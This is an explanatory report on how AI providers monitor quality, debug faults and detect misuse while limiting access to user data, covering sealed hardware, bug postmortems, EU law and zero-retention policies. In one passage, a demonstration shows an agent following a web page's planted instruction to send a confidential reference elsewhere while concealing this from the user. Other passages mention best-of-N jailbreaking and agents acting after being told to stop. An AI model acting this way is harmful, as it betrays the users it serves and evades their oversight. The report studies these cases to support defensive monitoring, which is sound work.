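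Analysts also have to write prompts without reading users' transcripts. Cheu and colleagues mention this restriction only as an obstacle to choosing contribution limits, but it also makes labelling errors harder to notice. If Gemma labelled therapy sessions as business meetings, the chart would show more business meetings and no sign of the mistake. Analysts can test a prompt on their own recordings, but users' recordings may be noisier, longer or in other languages.

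Side channels remain a weakness too. Cheu and colleagues list three: the length of encrypted data, the timing of programs and their pattern of memory access. For example, a longer recording produces a larger encrypted file, whose size the operator can see. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (2026) identifies several ways an insider could get around the differential privacy guarantee. Adding noise can reduce two of these leaks, and Google's open-source code already includes one of the fixes. The paper also finds that some side channels are inevitable in any system that, like Google's, uses several existing sealed machines.

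### What sealed AI services let operators log

Google built the analytics system to study usage. Services that answer users' requests inside sealed hardware also need operational data, because engineers have to know when a server fails. Apple, Google and Meta each describe what data can leave their machines.

| | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Google's Private AI Compute | Meta's Private Processing |
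|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Only structured entries that Apple has specified and audited in advance | Blocked unless a policy allows them | Only approved messages and fields |
| Metrics | A small, fixed set | Blocked unless a policy allows them | Numeric counters, and overall processor and memory use |
| Staff access during an outage | None | None | No interactive access |

Meta gives the most detail. Its structured log entries can hold a request ID, the operation, the type of error and a redacted error trace, much like a request record. For free-text messages, developers list useful patterns that contain no user data, and the filter blocks everything else. The unfiltered log stays inside the virtual machine. Engineers can also request a few extra diagnostics remotely, but Meta limits how often because frequent readings could expose user data.

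Crashes are a particular risk because a crash report can include whatever was in memory. Meta leaves out parts of the report that its software can't identify. At Google, Anderson and colleagues found that the servers remove user data from crash reports "as much as possible" and that no one can access the reports alone.

All three designs could export a success rate based on whether requests completed, but judge scores are harder to obtain. Apple promises to use personal data only for the operations a user has requested, which seems to rule out a judge that scores answers for Apple's own monitoring. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says that services needing aggregate insights use privacy technologies such as Google's sealed analytics system, so that Google sees only anonymous statistics.

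Meta's counters could technically carry a judge's verdicts. Developers review each counter first, and Meta then exports them all without further filtering because they contain only numbers. But an exact counter can reveal a single result. If the number of failed summaries rises from 411 to 412 while the machine handles one request, the summary for that request failed. Meta already hides the size of the traffic between some of its models so that its staff can't infer how a model has classified a message. An operator that exported judge verdicts would need to take similar care, for example by releasing only hourly totals with added noise.

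### Aggregation without sealed hardware

Cryptography can also hide individual values from the operator while revealing their total. One approach splits each value between two servers that belong to different organisations. Suppose a phone wants to report a 1. It sends the random number 731,204 to one server and 268,797 to the other. Neither number reveals the value alone, but they add up to 1,000,001, whose last six digits are 000001. Each server adds up the numbers it receives from all phones. The last six digits of the sum of the two totals give the true count, as long as it is below a million. Users have to trust the two organisations not to share their numbers with each other.

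Gascón and Raykova describe a method that needs only one message from each phone, whereas Google's earlier methods required phones to stay online for several rounds. The server adds up encrypted values without decrypting them. Small groups of phones hold the information needed to decrypt the total, with noise added, but not any individual value. Google also runs this method inside trusted execution environments. An attacker who broke the hardware would still not see individual values, because the values stay encrypted. Google plans to use the method to measure how well Android's safety features detect unwanted content.

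Phones could also add noise before uploading, but this makes the totals much less accurate. With randomised response, a standard method, the noise in a count from 100,000 phones would have a standard deviation of about 300 at ε = 1, compared with 1.4 if a trusted machine added the noise once.

All of these methods add up numbers, so something must first turn the content into numbers. In theory, a judge could score encrypted text without decrypting it. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, estimate that the cryptographic methods for doing this require 100 to 10,000 times more computation, which is impractical for large models. Anderson and colleagues are more pessimistic, saying that AI models need millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks these methods can handle today.

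A contract service could use cryptographic aggregation to count how often customers edit a date, since their browsers can detect the edit. With this method, a judge model would have to run on the customers' own computers, which may only have room for a small one.

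## Debugging without the failing input

Totals can show that quality has fallen, but an engineer repairing a fault usually wants an input that triggers it. In August and September 2025, three bugs were making Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's engineers often had no triggering input because internal privacy controls limited how and when they could look at users' conversations, especially those not sent in as feedback.

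### Anthropic's three overlapping bugs

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) reports that the company runs Claude on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and has to tune its software separately for each.

| Fault | Effect | Began | Rolled back or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers configured for much longer inputs | Worse answers | 5 August | From 4 September |
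| A wrong setting on TPU servers | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | 25 August | 2 September |
| A code change exposed a fault in the TPU compiler | The model sometimes couldn't choose the most probable next token | 25 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing error at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the original message, so some users got several bad answers in a row while others noticed nothing. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one misrouted message.

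Users noticed the problems before Anthropic's tests detected them. Complaints in early August looked like normal variation, and Anthropic investigated only when they became frequent and persistent in late August. It first saw the compiler fault in Haiku 3.5, then realised that complaints about Opus 3 fitted it too. It never reproduced the fault in Sonnet 4, but rolled back the change there as a precaution. Anthropic doesn't explain how it found the routing error. On its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), it thanks users for detailed reports that helped to identify and isolate the bugs.

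The company's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Engineers also had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers didn't immediately suspect that day's traffic change.

Anthropic lists its privacy controls among the obstacles but doesn't estimate how much delay they caused. Reading conversations would have confirmed that answers were getting worse, but probably wouldn't have revealed the causes, which were in the servers, not the prompts. Because of the compiler fault, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the result could depend on whether debugging tools were running.

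Most of Anthropic's remedies don't require reading more conversations. It developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run evaluations continuously on its production systems, much like the probes described earlier. It also began testing for unexpected characters before releases, and replaced the faulty shortcut for finding the most probable tokens with an exact method. It promised better tools for investigating users' feedback without weakening their privacy.

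### The Claude Code complaints of spring 2026

In March 2026, users complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces this to three product changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten waiting times. It reversed this on 7 April because users preferred better answers.
- On 26 March, it began deleting Claude's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. This should have happened once per session, but a bug repeated it on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
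- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic says neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems at first. Two unrelated experiments helped hide the deletion bug from staff, and confirming its cause took over a week. Anthropic doesn't mention privacy limits as a cause of delay this time. It says users made the fixes possible by sending in conversations or posting reproducible examples.

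Each request affected by the deletion bug also failed to find its earlier context in the cache, which saves Claude from processing the same text twice. Anthropic believes these cache misses are why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. A chart of the misses, split by whether a session had been idle for an hour, might have exposed the bug without anyone reading a conversation.

Other faults require both request data and transcripts to diagnose. In an April 2026 Hacker News comment, bcherny (Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code) described reading five transcripts for which a user had supplied feedback IDs. Request data showed that every request had used high effort, which ruled out the changed default as the cause. The transcripts showed that Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made up facts, such as the version of an API. Software could have counted reasoning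 tokens without storing text, but someone had to know which answers were false to link them to the missing reasoning.

There may also be no single fault to find. After complaints about OpenAI's coding tool, Tibo (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team blamed gradual shifts in behaviour and several smaller problems, having found no large problem that explained a consistent decline.

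### No-eyes debugging at Microsoft

The Microsoft practitioners who spoke of "no-eyes debugging" took part in a 2024 study by Nahar and colleagues. Its survey drew 332 responses, of which 182 covered language models. Among respondents, 58.1% had tried new kinds of usage data, and 24.8% had tried having a judge assess conversations that staff couldn't read. Nearly all of those who had tried such a judge found it at least somewhat useful, but their ratings measure satisfaction rather than the judge's accuracy. Fewer than 3% of the people invited to the survey responded, and the adoption figures are two years old.

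A judge's score doesn't explain a failure, so some teams collected more specific signals. One common set records whether a user saw a feature, tried it and kept the result. If many users try a feature but few keep the result, the problem is more likely to be the answers than the button's position. Some teams also counted how often the model apologised.

One team showed users the judge's rating and asked whether they agreed. Staff received the judge's and user's scores, but not the text. The team took a large gap between the scores as a sign that its prompts needed work. At Box, the same comparison could show whether the 49.5% for ORDINAL fields reflects a weak extractor or a judge that is too strict.

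### Narrowing the search with request records

An operator has several ways to look for the cause of a bad score. The table starts with those that reveal least.

| Method | What staff see | Under zero retention |
|---|---|---|
| Compare request records | No content | Possible |
| Reproduce the fault with invented inputs | Invented content | Possible |
| Have the customer search its own logs | The customer's answers | Possible if the customer keeps logs |
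| Ask the user to submit the case | One real case | Possible if the user still has it |
| Approve access for a limited time | Any case the approval covers | Only for future requests, by storing them temporarily |
| Have a model investigate inside sealed hardware | A written report | Impossible without stored content |

Splitting request records by server type could have helped with Anthropic's routing error. Suppose an operator's system normally succeeds on 82.1% of requests, but only on 62.1% of misrouted ones. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall success rate falls by 0.16 points. Detecting that drop would take about 900,000 requests before and after the change, or 90 days of traffic on each side at 10,000 requests a day. If the operator tracks each server type separately, about 34 misrouted requests are enough, and these arrive in about ten hours.

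This works only if the record includes the server type and a useful measure of success. Anthropic was later able to count misrouted requests by the hour, so it probably had the server data. It may not have had a quality score for live requests that it could split by server type.

Different log entries would have helped with the other two faults. Software could check each answer for characters from an unexpected alphabet and record only "yes" or "no". The compiler fault appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), so recording both might have narrowed the search.

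Searching many combinations produces false leads. Suppose each record has eight entries with five possible values each. That gives 40 groups to compare, and at a 5% false-alarm rate about two will look unusual by chance. Checking every pair of entries gives 700 groups and about 35 false leads. An engineer can treat each unusual group as a suspicion and test it on the next day's requests, without needing the content of old ones.

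### Reproducing the fault with invented inputs

Once the records indicate which kind of input fails, engineers can write similar inputs. For example, if ORDINAL fields fail mainly in scanned leases processed by the latest text converter, engineers can scan an invented lease containing "1st", run it through the old and new converters, and read every intermediate result.

Debugging a fault in a low-level calculation may not require even an invented conversation. Anthropic reduced the compiler fault to a short program, which gave correct results on ordinary processors, and sent it to the compiler's engineers, who could work on the fault without receiving any user's prompt.

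Intermittent faults take many attempts to reproduce. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests at random, an engineer needs 373 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If one of 64 recent changes introduced the fault, the engineer can test the version halfway through the list, rule out half of the changes, and repeat. This takes six rounds, or about 2,200 attempts, and each round that tests a faulty version has a 5% chance of missing the fault.

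These figures hold only if synthetic inputs trigger the fault as often as real ones do. If the fault occurs only when a faded stamp runs across the renewal clause, clean synthetic leases may never trigger it.

Engineers can also keep the inputs fixed and change one part of the system at a time. In 2026, Anthropic measured the 3% drop by removing lines from Claude Code's system prompt one by one and rerunning a broader set of evaluations. Weeks of internal testing with a narrower set had shown no decline.

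### Getting evidence from the customer

A customer may still have the failing document even if the operator deleted it. Claude Code, for example, stores session transcripts on the user's machine for 30 days by default, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. For organisations, the Compliance API captures transcripts of local sessions and stores them for six years by default, but Anthropic's *API and data retention* says it doesn't capture sessions under zero data retention.

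If customers store the operator's random request ID with each document, the operator can send a customer the IDs of 12 failed requests and ask what the documents have in common. The customer might reply that 11 are scanned faxes. The operator learns only that fact, and can then make its own faxed leases to test. This works only if the customer has the time and skill to search. The stored copies are also a security risk for the customer. Claude Code, for example, keeps its local transcripts in plain text.

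Engineers can get much more information by asking the user to submit the failing case. Users choose which cases to report, which makes their reports a poor basis for estimating accuracy. That bias matters less for debugging, because one reproducible failure can be enough to find a bug.

A Claude Code user who runs the `/feedback` command sends Anthropic the full conversation, including code, and Anthropic keeps it for five years. The tool's satisfaction survey records only a rating, but the user may then see a follow-up question about whether Anthropic can look at the transcript. If the user agrees, software removes recognisable API keys and tokens and uploads the rest unchanged, including source code. Anthropic keeps these transcripts for up to six months. Organisations with zero data retention never see the follow-up question, so the customers whose content Anthropic is least able to inspect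 also have fewer ways to share it.

A contract service could ask the customer for an altered lease instead of the original. Software on the customer's computer could replace the names and amounts, then send the altered lease through the extractor again. If the extractor still returns 12 February instead of the correct date, 1 March, the customer can submit the altered version. If the error disappears, the customer knows that one of the replaced details matters, and can restore them one at a time to find out which.

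When customers can't isolate the problem themselves, they can grant an engineer temporary access. The engineer states which requests are needed and why, and once the customer approves, access lasts for a set time and ends automatically. Under an eyes-off arrangement, the engineer can then read requests the operator already holds. If the operator retains nothing, the customer has to let it store new requests for a while.

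Suppose a fault affects 0.8% of requests and the customer sends 100 an hour. A two-hour window has an 80% chance of capturing at least one failure, but stores about 200 requests. The operator could store fewer by keeping only those whose outputs the judge marks as wrong. With the example judge from earlier, which catches 70% of errors, the chance of capturing a failure drops to about 67%. The judge also marks a tenth of correct outputs as wrong, so engineers would still receive some leases that the model handled correctly.

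### An investigator inside sealed hardware

A language model inside sealed hardware could read the lease instead of the engineer and send back only a report. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues built a system called CORDE that supports this, described in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026). Nothing derived from a user's data may leave the sealed machine until the software has *declared* it by recording its exact contents, recipient and stated reason in a log that the user can inspect.

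Sending a report to the provider takes four steps:

1. The investigating model writes the report, and software in the sealed machine prepares a declaration containing the whole text.
2. A separate sealed service adds the declaration to the log and confirms that it has done so.
3. The software sends the report. If the confirmation doesn't arrive, it sends nothing.
4. The user can later retrieve the log. Each entry has a number and a signature, so missing or altered entries cause an error.

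A dishonest provider might record declarations in one log and show users another. CORDE prevents this by giving each log its own cryptographic key. Before sending any data, the user's device uses attestation to check that the sealed machine is running the expected software and writing to the log with that key.

Shiina and colleagues demonstrated the system with invented data. A user gave an AI agent a support reference, told it to keep the reference confidential, and then asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a planted instruction to send the reference to another address without telling the user. The agent sent it, and its reply contained only the opening hours.

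The user saw in the log what the agent had sent and reported the incident to the provider without revealing the reference. The provider had an investigating model read the saved conversation inside the sealed machine and write a report of at most 150 words. The report traced the request to the text of the web page and replaced the reference with "[REDACTED]". CORDE recorded the report in the log before the provider received it.

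This single run shows that a provider can get a useful diagnosis without seeing the secret, but it doesn't show how often that would happen. The provider's prompt told the model to redact confidential values, and no other software enforced this. The model called the incident a "policy violation" rather than prompt injection, although its timeline pointed to the right cause. An investigating model also reads whatever the attacker wrote, so the attacker could plant an instruction to mislead it too.

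For the lease with the wrong effective date, a report might show that the extractor took the date beside the signatures. Engineers could then write a synthetic lease with the same layout and use it to debug the extractor. But CORDE doesn't combine different users' data, so the provider can't look for a pattern across 50 customers in one investigation. It would have to request a separate report for each customer and compare them. The investigator also needs saved conversations, which CORDE encrypts so that only approved sealed software can read them. An operator that has promised to keep no content, even encrypted, can't use CORDE this way.

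Declarations added little time in tests on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. Shiina and colleagues ran 723 tasks with and without CORDE, which increased the average task time by 0.44%, from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds. Agents made about 18.5 calls to outside services per task, and each declaration took 43 milliseconds. The agents made the same calls and completed the same share of tasks, 13.28%, in both conditions.

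The 0.44% figure is low partly because the model was slow. A declaration would add about 4% to a one-second request. Both versions also ran in sealed hardware, so the figure doesn't include the slowdown from moving there from ordinary servers.

CORDE makes disclosures visible but doesn't limit them. A provider could request 100 narrow reports about one lease and piece together most of its terms. All 100 would be in the log, but the customer would have to check it to find them. A report could also contain a hidden code that the customer doesn't recognise. Shiina and colleagues assume that providers will avoid such tricks because the log preserves the evidence and being caught would damage users' trust.

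Users also have to trust the hardware's manufacturer and whoever reviews CORDE's code. Automated checks cover much of the code that handles users' data, but not the software that runs the model. Reviewers have to trust that software to keep users' data separate and not to send it elsewhere. The design doesn't protect against side-channel attacks or control what recipients do with a report. If too many of the log's machines fail at once, the records can become permanently unreadable. Users would then get an error instead of an incomplete list, but they could no longer check what the provider had already received.

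## Records for audit and for detecting misuse

Engineers can often use an invented lease to repair a fault, but some questions are about a real lease. Suppose a bank runs a contract extractor on loan applicants' leases, and the model mistakes one applicant's yearly rent for a monthly rent. The bank refuses the loan because the rent looks unaffordable.

### Three needs that aggregates don't meet

The applicant may want to know why the bank refused the loan. An explanation needs the rent the model returned and the line of the lease it came from. The dashboard shows only that 82.1% of extractions succeed, and the request record shows only that the system returned a MONEY value and that the judge scored it 0.91. If the applicant still has the lease, the bank could run it again, but the old model version may no longer be available, and even the same version can give a different answer. The simplest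 solution is for the bank to keep the extracted values in the applicant's loan file, since the bank made the decision. The extraction service can then delete its own copy.

An auditor checking the operator's figures can use the request records to recount the successes and find out how the operator defines success. The records don't show whether the values that the judge passed were correct.

Some misuse is visible only across several requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Each question could be ordinary research, but together they may point to a cyberattack.

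Records that contain no prompts or documents can still reveal some attacks. In *best-of-N jailbreaking*, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the safety filter. If each variation has a 0.5% chance, 300 of them have a 78% chance of at least one success. But the filter also blocks nearly 300 requests from the same account, which would show up in a count of blocked requests per account.

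Houze's attacker triggers no blocks. Software could label each request by topic and list the accounts that ask about software weaknesses, remote access and detection tools, but security professionals ask about the same things. If ten attackers and 1,000 security professionals among a million accounts show this pattern, only about 1% of the listed accounts belong to attackers, and the labels don't show which ones.

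### What EU law requires

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, mostly favours deletion. Article 5 limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose, and lets an organisation keep it in identifiable form only for as long as that purpose requires. Leases name people, so it's hard to justify storing them all in case someone asks a question later.

Other parts of the GDPR give organisations reasons to keep evidence. Article 5 also requires the organisation to demonstrate that it complies. Article 15 gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that the organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. A general description of the model probably wouldn't be enough for the loan applicant.

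The EU AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Some duties fall on the company that develops the system and others on the organisation that uses it.

| Article | Duty | Are content-free records enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must automatically log events that help people identify risks and monitor how it works | Probably, for most systems |
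| 12(3) | Remote biometric identification systems must log the times of each use, the database searched, the input behind each match and the people who verified the result | No |
| 19 and 26 | Developers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise | Yes, if Article 12 doesn't require content |
| 72 | The developer must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life | Partly, because somebody has to check the judge |
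| 86 | A person affected by certain decisions can obtain an explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements | No, unless the decision-maker keeps the relevant values |

For most systems, Article 12 lists the purposes of logs but doesn't specify which entries they must contain. A record with the time, model version, error codes and judge's score partly serves those purposes. But a misread rent is the kind of event the log should help people find, and this record reveals it only if the judge detects the error. An operator that relies on content-free logs therefore has a much stronger legal argument if it also measures the judge's error rates.

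Operators have a reason to keep content out of these logs, because anything in them may have to stay there for at least six months. Article 19 makes an exception where data-protection law requires otherwise, but the operator would then have to work out which rule applies to each entry.

Many contract extractors fall outside these rules. The Act exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, and its preamble lists converting unstructured data into structured data as an example. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so an extractor that also rated loan applicants would still be high-risk.

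The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date these duties would start to apply to credit scoring and the other uses it lists. The Digital Omnibus, on which EU negotiators reached a provisional agreement in May 2026, moves that date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The GDPR's duty to minimise data has applied since 2018, years before the duty to log takes effect.

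### The 2025 preservation order

A court can also override an operator's deletion schedule. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including conversations users had erased, in the copyright case brought by The New York Times. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero data retention because the company had never held their data, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* (2026).

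OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended that September, but the court later ordered it to give the plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. A promise to delete logs after 30 days is therefore weaker than a promise never to store them.

If customers store the logs instead, it isn't clear whether a court could order their disclosure in a lawsuit against the AI provider. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had addressed this. In US civil cases, a party has to produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control". A provider whose software can read a customer's logs might have enough control over them, even if its staff never see them.

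### The exceptions to zero data retention

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. These can contain prompts, responses, and data derived from them, such as safety classifier results. OpenAI excludes the content of customers approved for zero data retention from these logs, with several exceptions.

| Situation | What OpenAI may keep | Can its staff read it? |
|---|---|---|
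| A classifier detects possible child sexual abuse in an image | The image | Yes |
| OpenAI declares a model ineligible and applies Private Retention | Flagged content and a sample of requests, encrypted on OpenAI's infrastructure | Only if the law requires it |
| OpenAI declares a model ineligible and applies Safety Retention | Content that classifiers flag as a possible violation | Yes |
| The customer uses a feature that depends on storage, such as uploaded files | The stored content, generally until the customer deletes it | The documentation gives no separate rule |
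| The system caches a prompt | Encrypted intermediate calculations, for up to 24 hours | The documentation gives no separate rule |

US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so the first exception applies under every setting. An operator that processes scanned documents can't promise its users that no image will reach a human reviewer.

For the second and third exceptions, OpenAI must first notify the affected customer in writing. It can use Safety Retention only if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, but the terms set no such condition for Private Retention. An operator that has promised its own users zero data retention therefore needs a plan for receiving a notice, such as switching to another model.

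Zero data retention also makes the customer responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's policies. An operator that deletes all prompts and documents must do this using only request records.

Anthropic's exceptions are broader and stated in general terms. Under its zero-retention agreements, it doesn't store inputs or outputs except as needed to comply with the law or combat misuse. It keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which are a kind of content-free record.

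### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models in June 2026. To use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, business customers had to let the company keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives best-of-N jailbreaking, state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as examples of misuse that becomes visible only across many requests.

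By default, no Anthropic employee can read this content. If automated systems flag it, a small group of approved reviewers can, and a log that they can't alter records each access. In June, Anthropic said it would keep content beyond 30 days only if it was part of a safety investigation or the law required it. The later version changes the first condition to content flagged by automated systems, which is broader because software can flag a conversation that nobody investigates. Anthropic's general policy allows it to store flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*.

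In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic wrote that the policy could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow, but that it needed the data to detect sophisticated attacks. Many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed the puzzles.

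OpenAI took the opposite position on 19 August, promising to keep offering zero data retention for its most capable models and previewing a new monitoring system, Private Safety Processing. It agreed that some serious risks appear only across several interactions, and added the example of an AI agent that keeps acting after a user tells it to stop. But it said that mandatory retention by the provider conflicts with many organisations' security duties and their promises to others. The Wall Street Journal saw the preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

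### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI began introducing the system to API customers in phases on 22 September 2026. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by an AI consultancy, summarises OpenAI's implementation guide. For a customer with zero data retention, monitoring takes five steps:

1. A safety classifier refers a request for further checks, or a sampling policy selects it.
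2. Software encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer mustn't delete it sooner.
3. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record's location, but no copy.
4. Automated systems analyse related records together.
5. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives an alert with a category and a severity. The customer receives the full alert.

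If the customer manages its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt a record. OpenAI is also developing an option to store the records itself, encrypted with keys the customer controls.

The first step limits what the system can find. If the classifier referred neither of the two requests in Houze's example and the sampling policy chose one request in 20 at random, the chance of storing both would be 0.25%. For a campaign of 100 requests, the chance of storing at least two would be 96%. To catch short attacks, the classifier has to refer requests that look only slightly suspicious.

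OpenAI uses the alert to decide whether to act against the customer's account. A customer that disagrees can investigate the alert using its own data, then share relevant material with OpenAI to appeal or to explain legitimate activity. OpenAI's staff can't read the content even after an alert, so an appeal depends on what the customer kept and is willing to share. A customer that deletes everything else may have only the 30-day records to support its case.

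This system preserves zero data retention at OpenAI, but the operator now retains some data. A contract service that has promised its users to delete every lease after processing would break that promise by storing some for 30 days, even encrypted. It would have to change its terms or use models that don't require this monitoring.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic then moved to a similar design. On 1 September, it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores the data used for monitoring in cloud accounts that customers control. Eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until the system was ready.

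According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, more than 100 customers helped develop the system. Many regulated businesses accepted that a person should check an alert but wanted their own staff to do it, because strict rules govern who may see legal advice or drug safety reports. Scott DePasquale heads a group of security chiefs from large US banks that advised Anthropic. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, he says the group's members specified who holds the data and the keys, and when a person may look.

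Automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen passwords or keys. The customer's security team receives the results as *Safety Cases*, which contain no prompts or responses, so the team has to find the conversations in its own storage.

Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that the system has been in public beta since late November, and Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026) reports that the first customers have it. Pogorelec also describes the kind of attack the system aims to detect, citing an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the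 next.

| | Private Safety Processing with zero data retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where content is stored | The customer's Amazon or Microsoft storage | The customer's Amazon or Google storage |
| What is stored | Requests chosen by a classifier or a sampling policy | A rolling window of traffic |
| Encryption keys | The customer can manage its own | The customer can manage its own |
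| Who runs the monitoring | OpenAI | Anthropic, or the cloud provider on Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed services |
| What the customer receives | Full alerts | Safety Cases without prompts or responses |
| Status | Phased introduction since September 2026 | Public beta; support for Microsoft Foundry still to come |

It's less clear how long customers must keep the data under Anthropic's system. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, which appeared before the official announcement, predicted that the 30-day requirement would remain. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models come with a new enterprise data* reports that customers can store the data under their own retention policies. A very short retention period would defeat the purpose, because the system has to compare requests over time.

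Customers also have to opt in to each of these protections separately: customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review. Anthropic charges nothing for them, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storage and data transfer.

### Objections to both systems

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that a company whose employees can't see the content may still run software that can. The software has to decrypt the text to analyse it, wherever the text is stored. When the comparison appeared in August, neither company had published its criteria for unsafe behaviour or an independent audit of its design. These systems help a customer a lot if it is worried about access by the provider's staff, but much less if it is worried about any access by the provider.

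Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, thinks Private Safety Processing is feasible but hard to verify. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), he argues that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. He describes Private Safety Processing as a way to detect misuse, not as a record for forensic investigations, and says it moves the burden of investigation to the customer. That burden is heavy for a small company, which may have no security team to read the alerts.

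Neither company's announcement gives figures for how many attacks its system catches or how often it raises false alarms. The customer can check for false alarms because it holds the conversations behind each alert. Missed attacks are harder to count. If the stored records include a random sample of all requests, reviewers could search it for misuse the classifier missed. But if one request in 100,000 is part of an attack, a sample of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing even one such request.

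### Who holds the record

An auditor checking the quality of answers faces a similar problem. What they can verify depends on who keeps the content.

| Who holds the content | What an auditor can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The operator or provider | A random sample of all requests | The holder could alter or leave out records, and one leak or court order could expose every customer |
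| Each customer | Requests that customers agree to open | Customers may refuse, or may have deleted the documents |
| Encrypted escrow, where one party stores the content and another holds the key | A random sample, if the key holder agrees | Losing the key destroys the evidence, and the two parties could collude |
| Nobody | The arithmetic behind the dashboard | The auditor has to trust the judge's scores |

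Suppose the auditor picks 300 requests at random. If the operator holds the content, people can check all 300 answers, and an accuracy of 82% would have a margin of error of about ±4 points. If customers hold it, perhaps only 240 requests will be available. If 197 of those answers (82%) are correct, accuracy across the full sample could be anywhere from 66%, if the other 60 are all wrong, to 86%, if they are all right. A larger sample wouldn't narrow this range unless more customers cooperated.

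Escrow could avoid this if customers agree in advance that an auditor may open a small random sample. For example, the operator could encrypt each lease with a separate key, store it for six months, and give the keys to an independent firm. The firm would release 300 keys to the auditor and destroy the rest at the end of that period. The operator would have to give up zero retention, but its staff still could not read the leases.

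The operator could also put only a random 1% of requests into escrow. At 10,000 requests a day, this would give the auditor 100 a day to choose from, and 99% of leases would never enter storage. The software has to select the requests before anyone knows whether the answers are right, or the operator could leave out those with wrong answers. A 1% sample would help the loan applicant little, because there is a 99% chance that it doesn't include their lease.

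### What hashes can prove

An operator that stores only request records can still make them *tamper-evident*, so that others can detect later changes. Software computes a hash of each record together with the previous record's hash, so changing one record changes every hash after it. The operator could still rewrite the whole chain, so it has to give the latest hash to an independent auditor, for example once a day. If the operator later changes a judge's score from 0.41 to 0.91, the chain will no longer match the auditor's hash.

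Sending an auditor the hash of a record protects the record only against changes made after the auditor receives the hash. An operator could write a false score into the record before hashing it, and the hash chain would still pass verification.

To connect a record to a real lease, the operator can add a second hash:

1. While the lease is still in memory, the server generates a long random number.
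2. It hashes the random number, the lease and the extracted values together, and adds the result to the request record.
3. It sends the random number to the customer with the answer, then deletes its own copy along with the lease.
4. If a dispute arises, the customer gives the auditor the lease, the extracted values and the random number. The auditor computes the hash again and compares it with the record.

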